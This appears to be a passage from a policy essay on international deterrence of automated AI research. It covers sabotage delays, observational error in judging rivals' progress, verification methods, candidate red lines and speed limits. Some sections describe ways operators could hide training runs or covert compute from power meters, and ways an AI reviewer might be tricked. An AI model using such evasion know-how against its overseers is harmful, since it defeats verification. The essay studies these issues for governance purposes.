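The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, study a related proposal to hold new models back from research. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. If the next model would make research 6 percent faster, six weeks without it would set research back by 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures model but gives a similar answer. The lost time would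 reach six weeks only if all research stopped.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right. Six weeks is a long time for a company whose competitors are a few months behind, because customers notice when a model comes out. But when dangerous capabilities arrive depends on the whole research effort, and pretraining one model is only part of that.

Restricting an input that all research needs has a much larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In its example, a company starts with 64 percent of its computing power in such research, so the limit would cut the research's share by about three-quarters. This forecast and Gould and Bostock's are not independent, because Larsen and Dean also published through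 the AI Futures Project, whose model Gould and Bostock used. If both are roughly right, covertly spoiling a single training run would achieve little, and an attacker would have to disable most of a developer's chips to gain a year.

A voluntary delay disrupts a project less than sabotage of the same length. Anthropic chose the date and could keep its staff and chips busy with other work. A saboteur would pick a worse moment, and the victim might have to take chips out of service and spend weeks checking which of its models it could still trust. An attack that held up pretraining for six weeks would therefore probably set the victim back by more than two or three days.

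Voluntary delay and sabotage also have different political effects. Competitors may see a voluntary delay as restraint and match it. A developer that suspects sabotage has a reason to hide its work and hurry, as Iraq did after 1981. It would also improve its security. Anthropic used its delay partly to improve its security, though it had not been attacked, which suggests that Hendrycks and his co-authors were right that the laboratories had been poorly protected.

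### What a delay is worth if danger jumps or climbs

In the invented example given earlier, the monthly chance of catastrophe either jumps from 0 to 2 percent or climbs by 0.1 percentage points a month. If the climb levels off at 2 percent, sabotage that sets the project back by three months removes 6 percentage points of risk in both cases. With a jump, the whole reduction comes in the three months when the project would otherwise have been over the threshold. With a steady climb, the reduction is spread over nearly two years and is at most 0.3 points in any month.

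A gradual rise therefore makes the delay less useful for bargaining, though no less valuable in total. If the danger instead jumps at a threshold, sabotage can hold a project just below it while the two governments negotiate over inspections and the danger is still low. If the talks fail, the attacker can strike again before the project crosses it.

If the danger rises gradually, there is no safe point at which to hold the project during talks, because the danger is already present when they begin and has grown by the time they end. To keep it level, the attacker would have to cancel every month's progress for as long as the talks lasted. It would also use up its best methods, because defenders repair the weaknesses that each attack exposes. If the first attack caused a delay of six months and each later one caused half as much as the one before, the total delay could never exceed twelve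 months. A year might be long enough to settle terms before the project crossed a sharp threshold, but on a gradual path the same danger would arrive a year later.

A state that could no longer prevent its rival from succeeding would have to threaten punishment instead. MIRI expects MAIM to shift toward punishment, because the threat of delay seems too weak to deter a rival that believes it is competing for world dominance. Punishment can be severe even when sabotage doesn't work. But if the rival's advance were gradual, the government would be threatening to attack power grids or armed forces because the rival's research had become slightly faster.

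Better cyberdefence could have a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a well-funded project might use many AIs to find and fix flaws in its own software, until even a powerful state could not break in. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone. They describe how a state might fire on a datacenter in the mistaken belief that its rival was training its most advanced system there, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. Like Sulmeyer, they observe that past cyberattacks have rarely achieved much, so the milder forms of sabotage may already be weak.

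### Why a delay may be enough

Supporters of deterrence can reply that sabotage doesn't have to stop a project, because they intend the standoff to be temporary. Delaney observes that even a successful defence would take time, effort and money, and that China might catch up in the meantime.

This is a good answer to the fear of domination. If the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, a six-month delay could remove half or all of it. Delay would then be a form of denial, since the leader would still get superintelligence but would not be the only one to have it. But the attacker must avoid being slowed as much itself. If each side delays the other by six months, as players in the tabletop exercises tend to do, the leader keeps its head start.

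A delay reduces the danger of losing control of AI only if people use the time for more than catching up, and use it well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a delay could help, because even a temporary slowdown would give researchers longer to work on alignment and governments longer to prepare. They find deterrence most worth considering if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is imminent and other ways of limiting the danger are still weak. A few months could matter a great deal then, but a developer recovering from sabotage may use them to rebuild and improve its security, and put off its safety research until it has caught up.

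## What a rival or an inspector would have to see

A government has to find out what a rival's AI project is doing before it can threaten the project or safely leave it alone. If danger begins at a threshold, observers have to determine whether an intelligence recursion is running. If danger rises smoothly, they have to measure how far the project has gone towards full automation, and any measurement will have some error.

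### Why the same error does more harm when progress is smooth

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an intelligence agency estimates a rival's research speedup. The error in the natural logarithm of its estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, so about two-thirds of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.35 of the truth. The agency raises the alarm when its estimate exceeds 5.

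If every project has a speedup of either 2 or 10, the agency is rarely wrong. A project at 2 sets off a false alarm only if the error exceeds ln(5/2) ≈ 0.92, about three standard deviations, which happens about 0.1 percent of the time. The agency misses a project at 10 about 1 percent of the time. But if progress is smooth, projects will also pass through the speedups in between.

| True speedup | Chance of an alarm |
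|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 4.5 | 36% |
| 5.5 | 62% |
| 7 | 87% |
| 10 | 99% |

An alarm about a project at 4.5 is not a gross mistake, since the project is nearly as dangerous as one at 5, but it weakens deterrence, which works only if crossing the line is much riskier than staying behind it. Going from 2 to 10 raises the chance of an alarm by 99 percentage points, but going from 4.5 to 5.5 raises it by only 26. A leader who stopped at 4.5 to avoid an attack would still set off the alarm more than a third of the time.

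Moving the alarm threshold doesn't solve this. To limit false alarms to 1 percent for a project at 4.5, the agency would have to set the threshold at about 9, and it would then miss a project at 8 about two-thirds of the time. To tell a project at 4.5 from one at 5.5 with a 5 percent chance of error either way, it would have to reduce the standard deviation to about 0.06. It would need to average about 24 independent estimates to do that, and estimates that rely on the same spies and satellites are not independent.

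An outsider's error may be larger than 0.3. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's acceleration has an 80 percent chance of containing the truth, even the estimate by evaluators working inside the company had a standard deviation of about 0.33. Developers are also vague about their own position. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models.

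The error matters less if the speedup grows quickly. When the speedup doubles every year, an error of 0.3 amounts to about five months of progress, so a project could spend a long time near the line. When it doubles every two months, the same error is less than a month of progress. Very fast smooth progress is therefore almost as easy to classify as a sudden jump, but it leaves the observer little time to respond.

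### Four reasons observers may be wrong

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives examples of both kinds of mistake in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In a false positive, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was making rapid progress toward superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States could then start a conflict needlessly. In a false negative, American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China would get superintelligence first.

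Arnold expects such mistakes partly because the things that are easiest to watch, such as chips and datacenters, are unreliable guides to progress. Progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, cost far less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come too fast for intelligence agencies to recognise it and for governments to act.

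Monitoring is also difficult because AI development is dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. Spying can itself provoke a rival, because an agent who can measure a laboratory's progress can probably also steal its secrets. Each side also has a reason to spread false information that makes its own progress look slower.

A fast breakthrough is mainly a problem for observers if danger jumps. Unreliable proxies are a greater problem if danger rises gradually, because observers then have to measure it accurately, not just notice that something drastic has happened. The surprise over R1 was an error of measurement, since officials had misjudged how good a Chinese model could be and how little it would cost but had not missed a recursion.

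Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they did to the warning about premature attacks, that any race to superintelligence has this problem. They add that states won't hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and that deterrence gives them one. They are right that the proposal did not create the uncertainty. But it could make the uncertainty more dangerous, because a government that has prepared sabotage and promised to use it is more likely to act on a mistaken estimate than one that only watches.

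### What each method could show

Researchers have proposed many ways to monitor AI development. Few of them would reveal how much of the research AI is doing.

| Method | Could it detect a recursion? | Could it measure the degree of automation? | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and suppliers' records | No, but they can help locate datacenters | No | Available now |
| Power meters | No, but they can detect large training runs | No | Simulations and small hardware tests |
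| Records of how a company divides its computing power | Yes, if the records are honest | Roughly | Companies can compile them, but outsiders can't fully check them |
| Resident inspectors | Yes, at sites they can enter | Roughly | At work in a few American companies, by invitation |
| AI inspectors that report only a verdict | Possibly | Possibly | Speculative |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests finding hidden datacenters with satellite and infrared images and information from suppliers of their specialised parts. Inspectors could also check building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites.

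These methods are best at finding large facilities, and much research needs only small ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But researchers need far more chips to check that an idea works at scale, so a serious project would be easier to find than a single experiment.

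*Large training runs.* The MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments would ideally ban dangerous AI development itself. But people understand the dangers too poorly to verify such a ban, so the report focuses on large training runs as a proxy.

A power meter can pick up AI training because the chips compute together and then exchange results, which makes their power use rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations where the operator wasn't hiding anything, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter would need to take only two readings a second and could stay outside the operator's control.

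The team then tested eight ways to hide a training run. The only one that often worked was to vary greatly how much work the chips did between exchanges. Its strongest version hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of the runs. In a small experiment, hiding this way took 93 to 267 percent more computing power to train a model equally well. However, all the power readings were simulated, and other programs with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

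Power meters are much worse at measuring how much computing has taken place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy a calculation uses depends on things the operator controls, such as the number format and the chip's voltage. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work that could honestly use between 100 and 140 units of energy. If it does the work with only 100 units of energy, it can use the other 40 for secret work without looking suspicious. If each unit of secret work takes half a unit of energy, and the chips have enough spare time, it could hide 80 units of work.

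In measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst-case upper limit on the work an operator could hide was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The limit can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. The researchers found an operator could actually hide at least 41 percent. The limit fell to 5.9 percent only under strict extra conditions, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

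Even with a perfect power meter, an inspector could not determine who was directing the research. Automated researchers would do much of their work through inference (running a trained model), which companies also use to serve customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a datacenter's link to the outside world to check that the datacenter ran no undeclared workloads. This leaves open how to tell whether a declared workload complies with the rules.

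Company records would be more informative. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend tracking how companies distribute their computing power, including the split between customers and internal AI agents, and reporting it to governments in confidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests comparing how much computing power goes to human-designed and AI-designed experiments. A sudden jump in the share going to AI-designed experiments could reveal a recursion, and a steady rise would give a rough measure of progress towards one.

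*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that counting how much work AI does can put quantity above quality. Two laboratories might each give 40 percent of their computing power to AI agents, but people might choose every experiment in one while the agents choose them in the other. The paper proposes measuring how much computing power agents can allocate at their own discretion. It also suggests planting flawed proposals among those the agents submit and counting how many the staff reject. A low count would show that staff still had the right to approve decisions but had stopped exercising judgement.

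A foreign government would have to trust such records. Scher thinks AI companies could easily add AI research to the uses their automated filters look for, but would struggle to prove to outsiders that the filters covered everything.

*People on site.* Scher catalogues 28 possible verification mechanisms. Whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering would be straightforward to set up, but much of the chip monitoring needs further research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a precedent for resident inspectors, having stationed them full time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has yet.

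Scher considers secret datacenters the hardest problem. A secret project still needs chips and skilled researchers, and some of the researchers might talk. Once AI can do the research, chips and a capable model may be enough. Gradual automation would therefore leave fewer people who could reveal the project as it became more dangerous.

*AI inspectors.* Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems will one day examine a project's code and commands on site, then report only whether the project is creating destabilising models. They call this "speculative but increasingly plausible". Programmers already use AI to look for bugs in code, but Scher notes that foreign inspectors would have to know that the review happened every time and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. Both governments would also have to trust the same AI. Arnold thinks it is unwise to rely on tools that may not arrive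 until after AI has passed critical thresholds.

### The dead zone for arms control

A government may refuse inspections even when inspectors could find the answer. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement would reveal too much for governments to accept. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need detailed access to tell them apart. AI is also so deeply built into the economy and the armed forces that this access would expose many other secrets.

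Nuclear inspections avoided this dilemma because nuclear technology is confined to a few specialised facilities. An IAEA inspector who visits a power plant learns little about the country's conventional forces. An inspector of advanced AI models might have to see their algorithms, their training data and the plans for using the models. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. They propose making military AI visibly different from civilian AI, but this would do little to expose a recursion, which could run entirely inside a civilian company.

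*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more hopeful. It points out that advanced chips resemble nuclear material in that inspectors can count them and their supply chain is concentrated. It quotes Baker's judgement that, with preparation, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than the challenges nuclear arms control managed. But it notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

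The work on power meters suggests that the dead zone is less of an obstacle when the question is yes-or-no. A meter on a cable can show that a large training run is under way without revealing any code. If the danger rises gradually, inspectors have to measure the degree of automation, which is more intrusive. They need to find out who proposes the experiments, who reviews them and how much computing power the agents control, and from this a rival would also learn how the laboratory works.

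Monitoring may also have to become faster over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two rivals. They can cooperate as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from the agreement. But if computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves less time to respond. In one example the agreement can last almost 19 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32.

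### Threats that depend on the transparency they are meant to win

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help inspectors gain access, because a state that fears an attack has a reason to let them confirm that its datacenters are only serving customers. MIRI objects that this is circular. The threat deters automated research only if the state making it can tell when that research has begun. If that state needs inspections to tell, it cannot use the threat to obtain them.

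MIRI suggests that a state could threaten easily identified targets, such as ordinary AI services or assets unrelated to AI, until its rival accepts inspections. It says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. A government that admitted inspectors under such pressure would also have a strong reason to mislead them. MIRI prefers an earlier red line that outsiders can monitor, such as one on chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power.

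Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a more gradual way out, in which deterrence begins with each state's own spying and develops into international verification. A state with rough intelligence could make a rough threat, which might gain it some access and so let it make the next threat more precise. This works best if danger has a threshold. In the invented example, an agency with a standard error of 0.3 can tell a speedup of 2 from one of 10, so it would have good evidence for its first threat. It could not tell a speedup of 4.5 from one of 5.5, and a rival accused on such weak evidence could plausibly deny it.

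A state could also threaten to act if its rival refuses to admit inspectors. Refusal is easy to see, so this would break the circle. But the dead zone gives innocent governments strong reasons to refuse, and treating secrecy as evidence of guilt can be disastrous. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it took Iraq's incomplete cooperation with inspectors as evidence of chemical and biological weapons, but it found no stockpiles afterwards.

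### Evaluators inside the AI companies

AI companies already invite some outside inspection of their automated research. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but such tests show what a model can do, not how the company uses it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and five passages it had removed from the public version of its risk report, and answered more than two dozen questions.

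The companies went further late in the year. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

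These arrangements show that outsiders can study automated research from inside a company without halting its work. But they may not get a precise answer even when the company cooperates, as METR's wide range for Anthropic shows.

Inspectors from a rival state would have a harder task than METR. Anthropic can show METR algorithms that it would never show a Chinese official, because METR is not a competitor. A rival's inspector might also suspect that a redaction hid a recursion, while METR can accept that it protects a trade secret. Foreign inspectors would also have to establish that the government had no second project elsewhere, whereas Anthropic's evaluators study only the company that invited them.

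The threat of sabotage might lead a host country to turn inspectors away even if it had nothing to hide. Inspectors who learned enough to judge a project would also learn which buildings, computer systems and people it depended on. If their government had promised to attack dangerous projects, it could use their report to choose targets.

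## Drawing a line where the danger has none

If the danger of automated AI research rises smoothly, no point is an obvious red line, so governments would have to choose one. Deterrence could still work, because a leading state holds back when it expects to be attacked for crossing the line, and it can expect that even if the danger doesn't rise sharply there. The harder problem is getting two governments to share the same expectation of where an attack would follow.

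### Lines that rest on expectation

People can often settle on the same answer without talking, if one answer stands out. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, calls such an answer a focal point. In one of his informal experiments, two players commanded opposing forces on a map with a river, and each secretly drew the line their troops would occupy. The troops would clash if the lines overlapped or left a gap. About two-thirds of the players drew their line exactly along the river, while the other 15 drew 14 different lines. The river wasn't an especially fair boundary, but each player could expect the other to think of it.

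Schelling argues that focal points matter even when people can talk. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent can retreat to 50 and stop there, but if he retreats to 49, he looks likely to keep retreating. Schelling concludes that a tacit agreement needs terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, because someone who stops at an arbitrary point on a scale has no good reason for stopping there. Someone who stops at a focal point can at least argue that there is no other obvious place to stop.

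The best evidence that such a line can last is the record of nuclear weapons since 1945. By about 1960, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so the two kinds overlapped in power. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, had already complained in 1953 of a "false distinction" between them. Governments kept to the distinction anyway. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) calls it a convention that grew stronger with every year that nobody broke it. He also describes an even more arbitrary line from the Korean War. The United States did not bomb airbases in China, and Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips before attacking American targets, so their raids counted as coming from North Korea.

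An AI red line would start with fewer advantages than the nuclear one. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable whatever its size, and the nuclear convention had decades to grow while the technology changed fairly slowly. Schelling warns that people who dislike a line can weaken it by crossing it where little is at stake. American arms controllers opposed even peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those proposed for digging canals, because they would get the world used to nuclear explosions. For the same reason, a ban on fully automated AI research might have to cover even harmless cases. A laboratory that let a few AIs improve a tiny model unsupervised would endanger nobody, but it would make the next exception easier to defend.

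### Experiments with a hidden threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether groups can avoid a shared disaster when they don't know exactly what would trigger it (*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 2012). They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, without telling them that it was meant to study climate change. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

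When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, groups bought 151 on average, and eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In another version, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips. These players proposed higher targets, but their groups bought only 77 chips on average, and every group suffered the loss. When players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it.

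The players' incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the tenth can avoid a €15 loss by spending €6. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 that every chip pays, the buyer gets back €0.20, so an expensive chip is a bad purchase. More generally, suppose the loss is *X*, an expensive chip costs *c* and pays each player *b*, and the possible thresholds span a range *R*. Buying the chip makes sense for a self-interested player only if

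*X*/*R* + *b* ≥ *c*, or *R* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*)

The experiment's figures put the limit at 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested ranges on both sides of this limit, with ten groups for each.

| Where the threshold could be | Groups that bought enough to be safe | Players who kept their pledges |
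|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. So cooperation partly survived when the uncertainty was 5 chips either way, but collapsed when it was 10.

In a related experiment with no threshold, each extra chip brought the same small benefit, and groups bought only 49 chips on average (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014, *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*). This version most closely matches a gradual rise in AI danger. People did least when the harm rose smoothly, somewhat more when they feared a threshold at an unknown point, and enough only when they knew almost exactly where the threshold was.

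### What carries over to armed rivals

Losing control of AI resembles the loss in these games because it could harm every state, whichever one caused it. Domination by one state is different, because the state that crosses the threshold first may win. The experiments are therefore evidence about only one of the two motives for sabotage, preventing a loss of control.

Even for loss of control, two governments might tolerate more uncertainty than the students did. By the formula, the tolerable range grows with the loss. If each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, self-interested players could have cooperated with the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. A government that expected a loss of control to destroy its country would have a strong reason for caution over a wide range. Two states would also be less tempted to free-ride than ten players, because each state receives half of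 the benefit of its own restraint instead of a tenth. But the players agreed about the odds because they could all see the wheel, whereas governments may disagree about whether the danger exists.

The students could not punish one another, and they played for small sums in a single round. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a natural threshold is too uncertain to deter people, governments need penalties of their own. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty which protects the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The threat of sabotage could serve as such a penalty for dangerous AI research. Governments can tell each other at what point they would respond, even though they can't negotiate where a disaster begins.

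This is the best argument for an agreed line, and also for making that line precise. If the leading state has only a rough idea of what would bring an attack, its rival has replaced one uncertain threshold with another. A precise line would still not guarantee success. Both groups that failed with a known threshold failed because one player contributed far less than promised, and one government or laboratory could wreck an AI agreement in the same way.

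### Four candidate lines

A good red line would be easy to see, hard to approach in small steps, and far enough from the danger to leave time for a response, and it would sacrifice few benefits. None of the main candidates has all four qualities.

| Candidate line | Easy to see? | Hard to slice? | Far from danger? | Cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | No | No | No | Yes |
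| Measured dangerous capabilities | Only with access to the model | No | Depends on the score chosen | Fairly |
| Cap on training compute | Fairly, for large runs | Partly | At first, but the margin shrinks | Less so |
| Chip fabrication or concentrated computing power | Yes | Fairly | Yes | No |

Drawing the line at fully automated research restricts little that the public would miss, since a company could still sell AI services and use AI to assist its researchers. It does badly on the other tests because the change from assisted to automated research is gradual and mostly hidden, and it comes late.

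States could draw the line at dangerous capabilities. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology among the critical ones. A line at these abilities would be closer to the actual harm. But MIRI points out that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be, even at a narrow task such as finding software vulnerabilities. Further training and better tools can also make a model more capable after it has passed its tests. A developer could therefore cross the line by accident and find out later. By then, sabotage would have to destroy every copy of the finished model instead of interrupting its training.

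*Training compute.* *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed limiting the computing power used to train advanced AI. A cap has some qualities of a focal point, since a training run is either over the limit or not, and governments could choose a round number. Schelling observed that negotiators are drawn to round numbers. For example, after long talks about who should pay for a postwar relief agency, governments settled on 1 percent of each country's national product.

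A fixed cap on training compute would grow weaker every year, because the same amount of computing produces more capable AI. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal for international control of AI, estimates that better algorithms and other improvements make fixed hardware roughly ten times as effective each year. At that rate, a cap set a hundredfold below the dangerous level would lose its whole margin in two years. Governments would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would reopen the argument over where the line should be. They could instead agree in advance to lower it by the same factor every January, which would at least give them a stable rule. But even a falling cap on training would not stop a laboratory from running thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers.

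*Chips and concentrated computing power.* MIRI prefers to draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in datacenters for frontier AI. Few companies can make the best chips, and new factories take years to build, so outsiders would have plenty of warning. MIRI accepts that this would delay other benefits of advanced AI, because the line would be meant to prevent such systems from being developed at all, not to stop developers at the last step.

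As of late 2026, states are already well past any line that MIRI would have drawn before today's largest datacenters. Schelling noted that parties tend to agree on the status quo, so governments might find it easier to stop adding chips than to give up those they have. But a freeze would leave the existing chips running while algorithms improved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds that outsiders can currently see frontier projects because the projects need many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change.

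### Early lines and late lines

Observers who can't measure a project precisely have to place their line further from the danger. Suppose two governments agree that no project should speed up research more than tenfold. In the example from the previous section, an agency whose estimates had a standard error of 0.3 (in the natural logarithm of the speedup) had to raise the alarm at an estimated speedup of about 5 to catch 99 percent of projects whose true speedup was 10.

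The agency must also leave its government time to respond. If the speedup doubles every six months and the government takes three months to respond, the agency must catch the project at a speedup of about 7. To do so with the same reliability, it must raise the alarm at about 3.5. If inspectors reduced the agency's error to 0.1, it could wait until 5.6. Better inspection would therefore let the project continue about four months longer at the same level of safety.

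A line at chip factories avoids most of this measurement error, since factories are visible by satellite. But governments would still have to guess how much research a given number of chips could support, and would have to set the limit low in case even a few chips could support a lot. Drawing the line this early also makes the threat of sabotage harder to believe, because hospitals, banks and phone companies need chips as well as AI laboratories. A government that attacked a chip factory would certainly damage the economy, to prevent a danger that might be years away.

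Hendrycks and Khoja would start with the late line, at automated research. If that turns out to be too close to superintelligence, they argue, the inspections set up to detect it could help governments commit to earlier lines with wider margins. They also think more finely graded limits would require verification. If the danger rises gradually, they are right about measurement. Inspectors who could see how much computing power a laboratory gave to automated researchers could tell a threefold speedup from a fivefold one, and outsiders mostly could not.

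Tightening the limit later may be harder politically. A government that admitted inspectors to check for fully automated research, and then had to accept a stricter limit, would be like the negotiator who has retreated to 49 percent, with no obvious place to stop conceding. If it foresaw this, it might refuse the first inspection. The two sides could reduce that fear by agreeing on the whole sequence of limits at the start. MIRI's earlier line requires less trust from the beginning, but it also requires states to give up much more.

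### Limits on speed

All of these lines restrict how far AI may go, whereas a speed limit restricts how fast it gets there. A speed limit suits a gradual rise in danger better because nobody has to find a point where the danger jumps. Drivers accept a limit of 50 kilometres an hour even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous.

Support for limits of this kind grew quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The same month, a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate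 a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify.

In November, Amodei (2026) became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing speed limits as one of five principles for legislation. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety research. Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

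A wait between models has little effect unless they would otherwise arrive quickly. Suppose each model helps build the next and speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. A 90-day wait allows about four models a year, so research can become at most about 5 times as fast in that year. A 60-day wait allows six models, which could make research about 11 times as fast. A 14-day wait sets no practical limit, because it allows 26 models, which could make research nearly 38,000 times as fast.

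Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days and the 14-day wait by only 37. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's offer far too small. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of recursive self-improvement before AI reached the level he fears, but six 14-day waits would still add up to only 84 days.

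Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. The comparison assumes there is a cliff. If there is, and nobody can find it in time, a slower car still goes over it. If the danger instead rises gradually and safety research can reduce it, slower progress gives that research a better chance of keeping up. The value of a speed limit therefore depends on how many extra months it gives safety researchers and how much they can achieve in them.

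A speed limit that both states obeyed would also reduce the fear of domination without requiring the leader to give up its head start, because the same head start produces a smaller capability gap when research is slower.

A developer that improved its model slightly every week might still never trigger a waiting period, because the period applies only to a new model that is strong enough to qualify. A limit on total progress over a year would close this gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI kept improving at twice its former pace, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

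Regulators would then need a reliable measure of progress. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the data. If the law limited companies to 1.5 times the old pace, the same company could be well under the limit by one reasonable method and far over it by another.

### Enforcing a speed limit between states

American law could bind American companies, but Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. International coordination is therefore probably necessary. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. He welcomes a White House agreement to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline cannot make either government slow down.

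Evaluators inside a company could check a waiting period fairly easily, since they would only need to know when training ended and what the company did with the model afterwards, but a foreign intelligence agency might not know either of these things. Outsiders would find a limit on yearly progress even harder to check, because they would have to estimate how advanced a project was at two different times and subtract. If the two estimates had independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error in the difference would be about 1.4 times as large.

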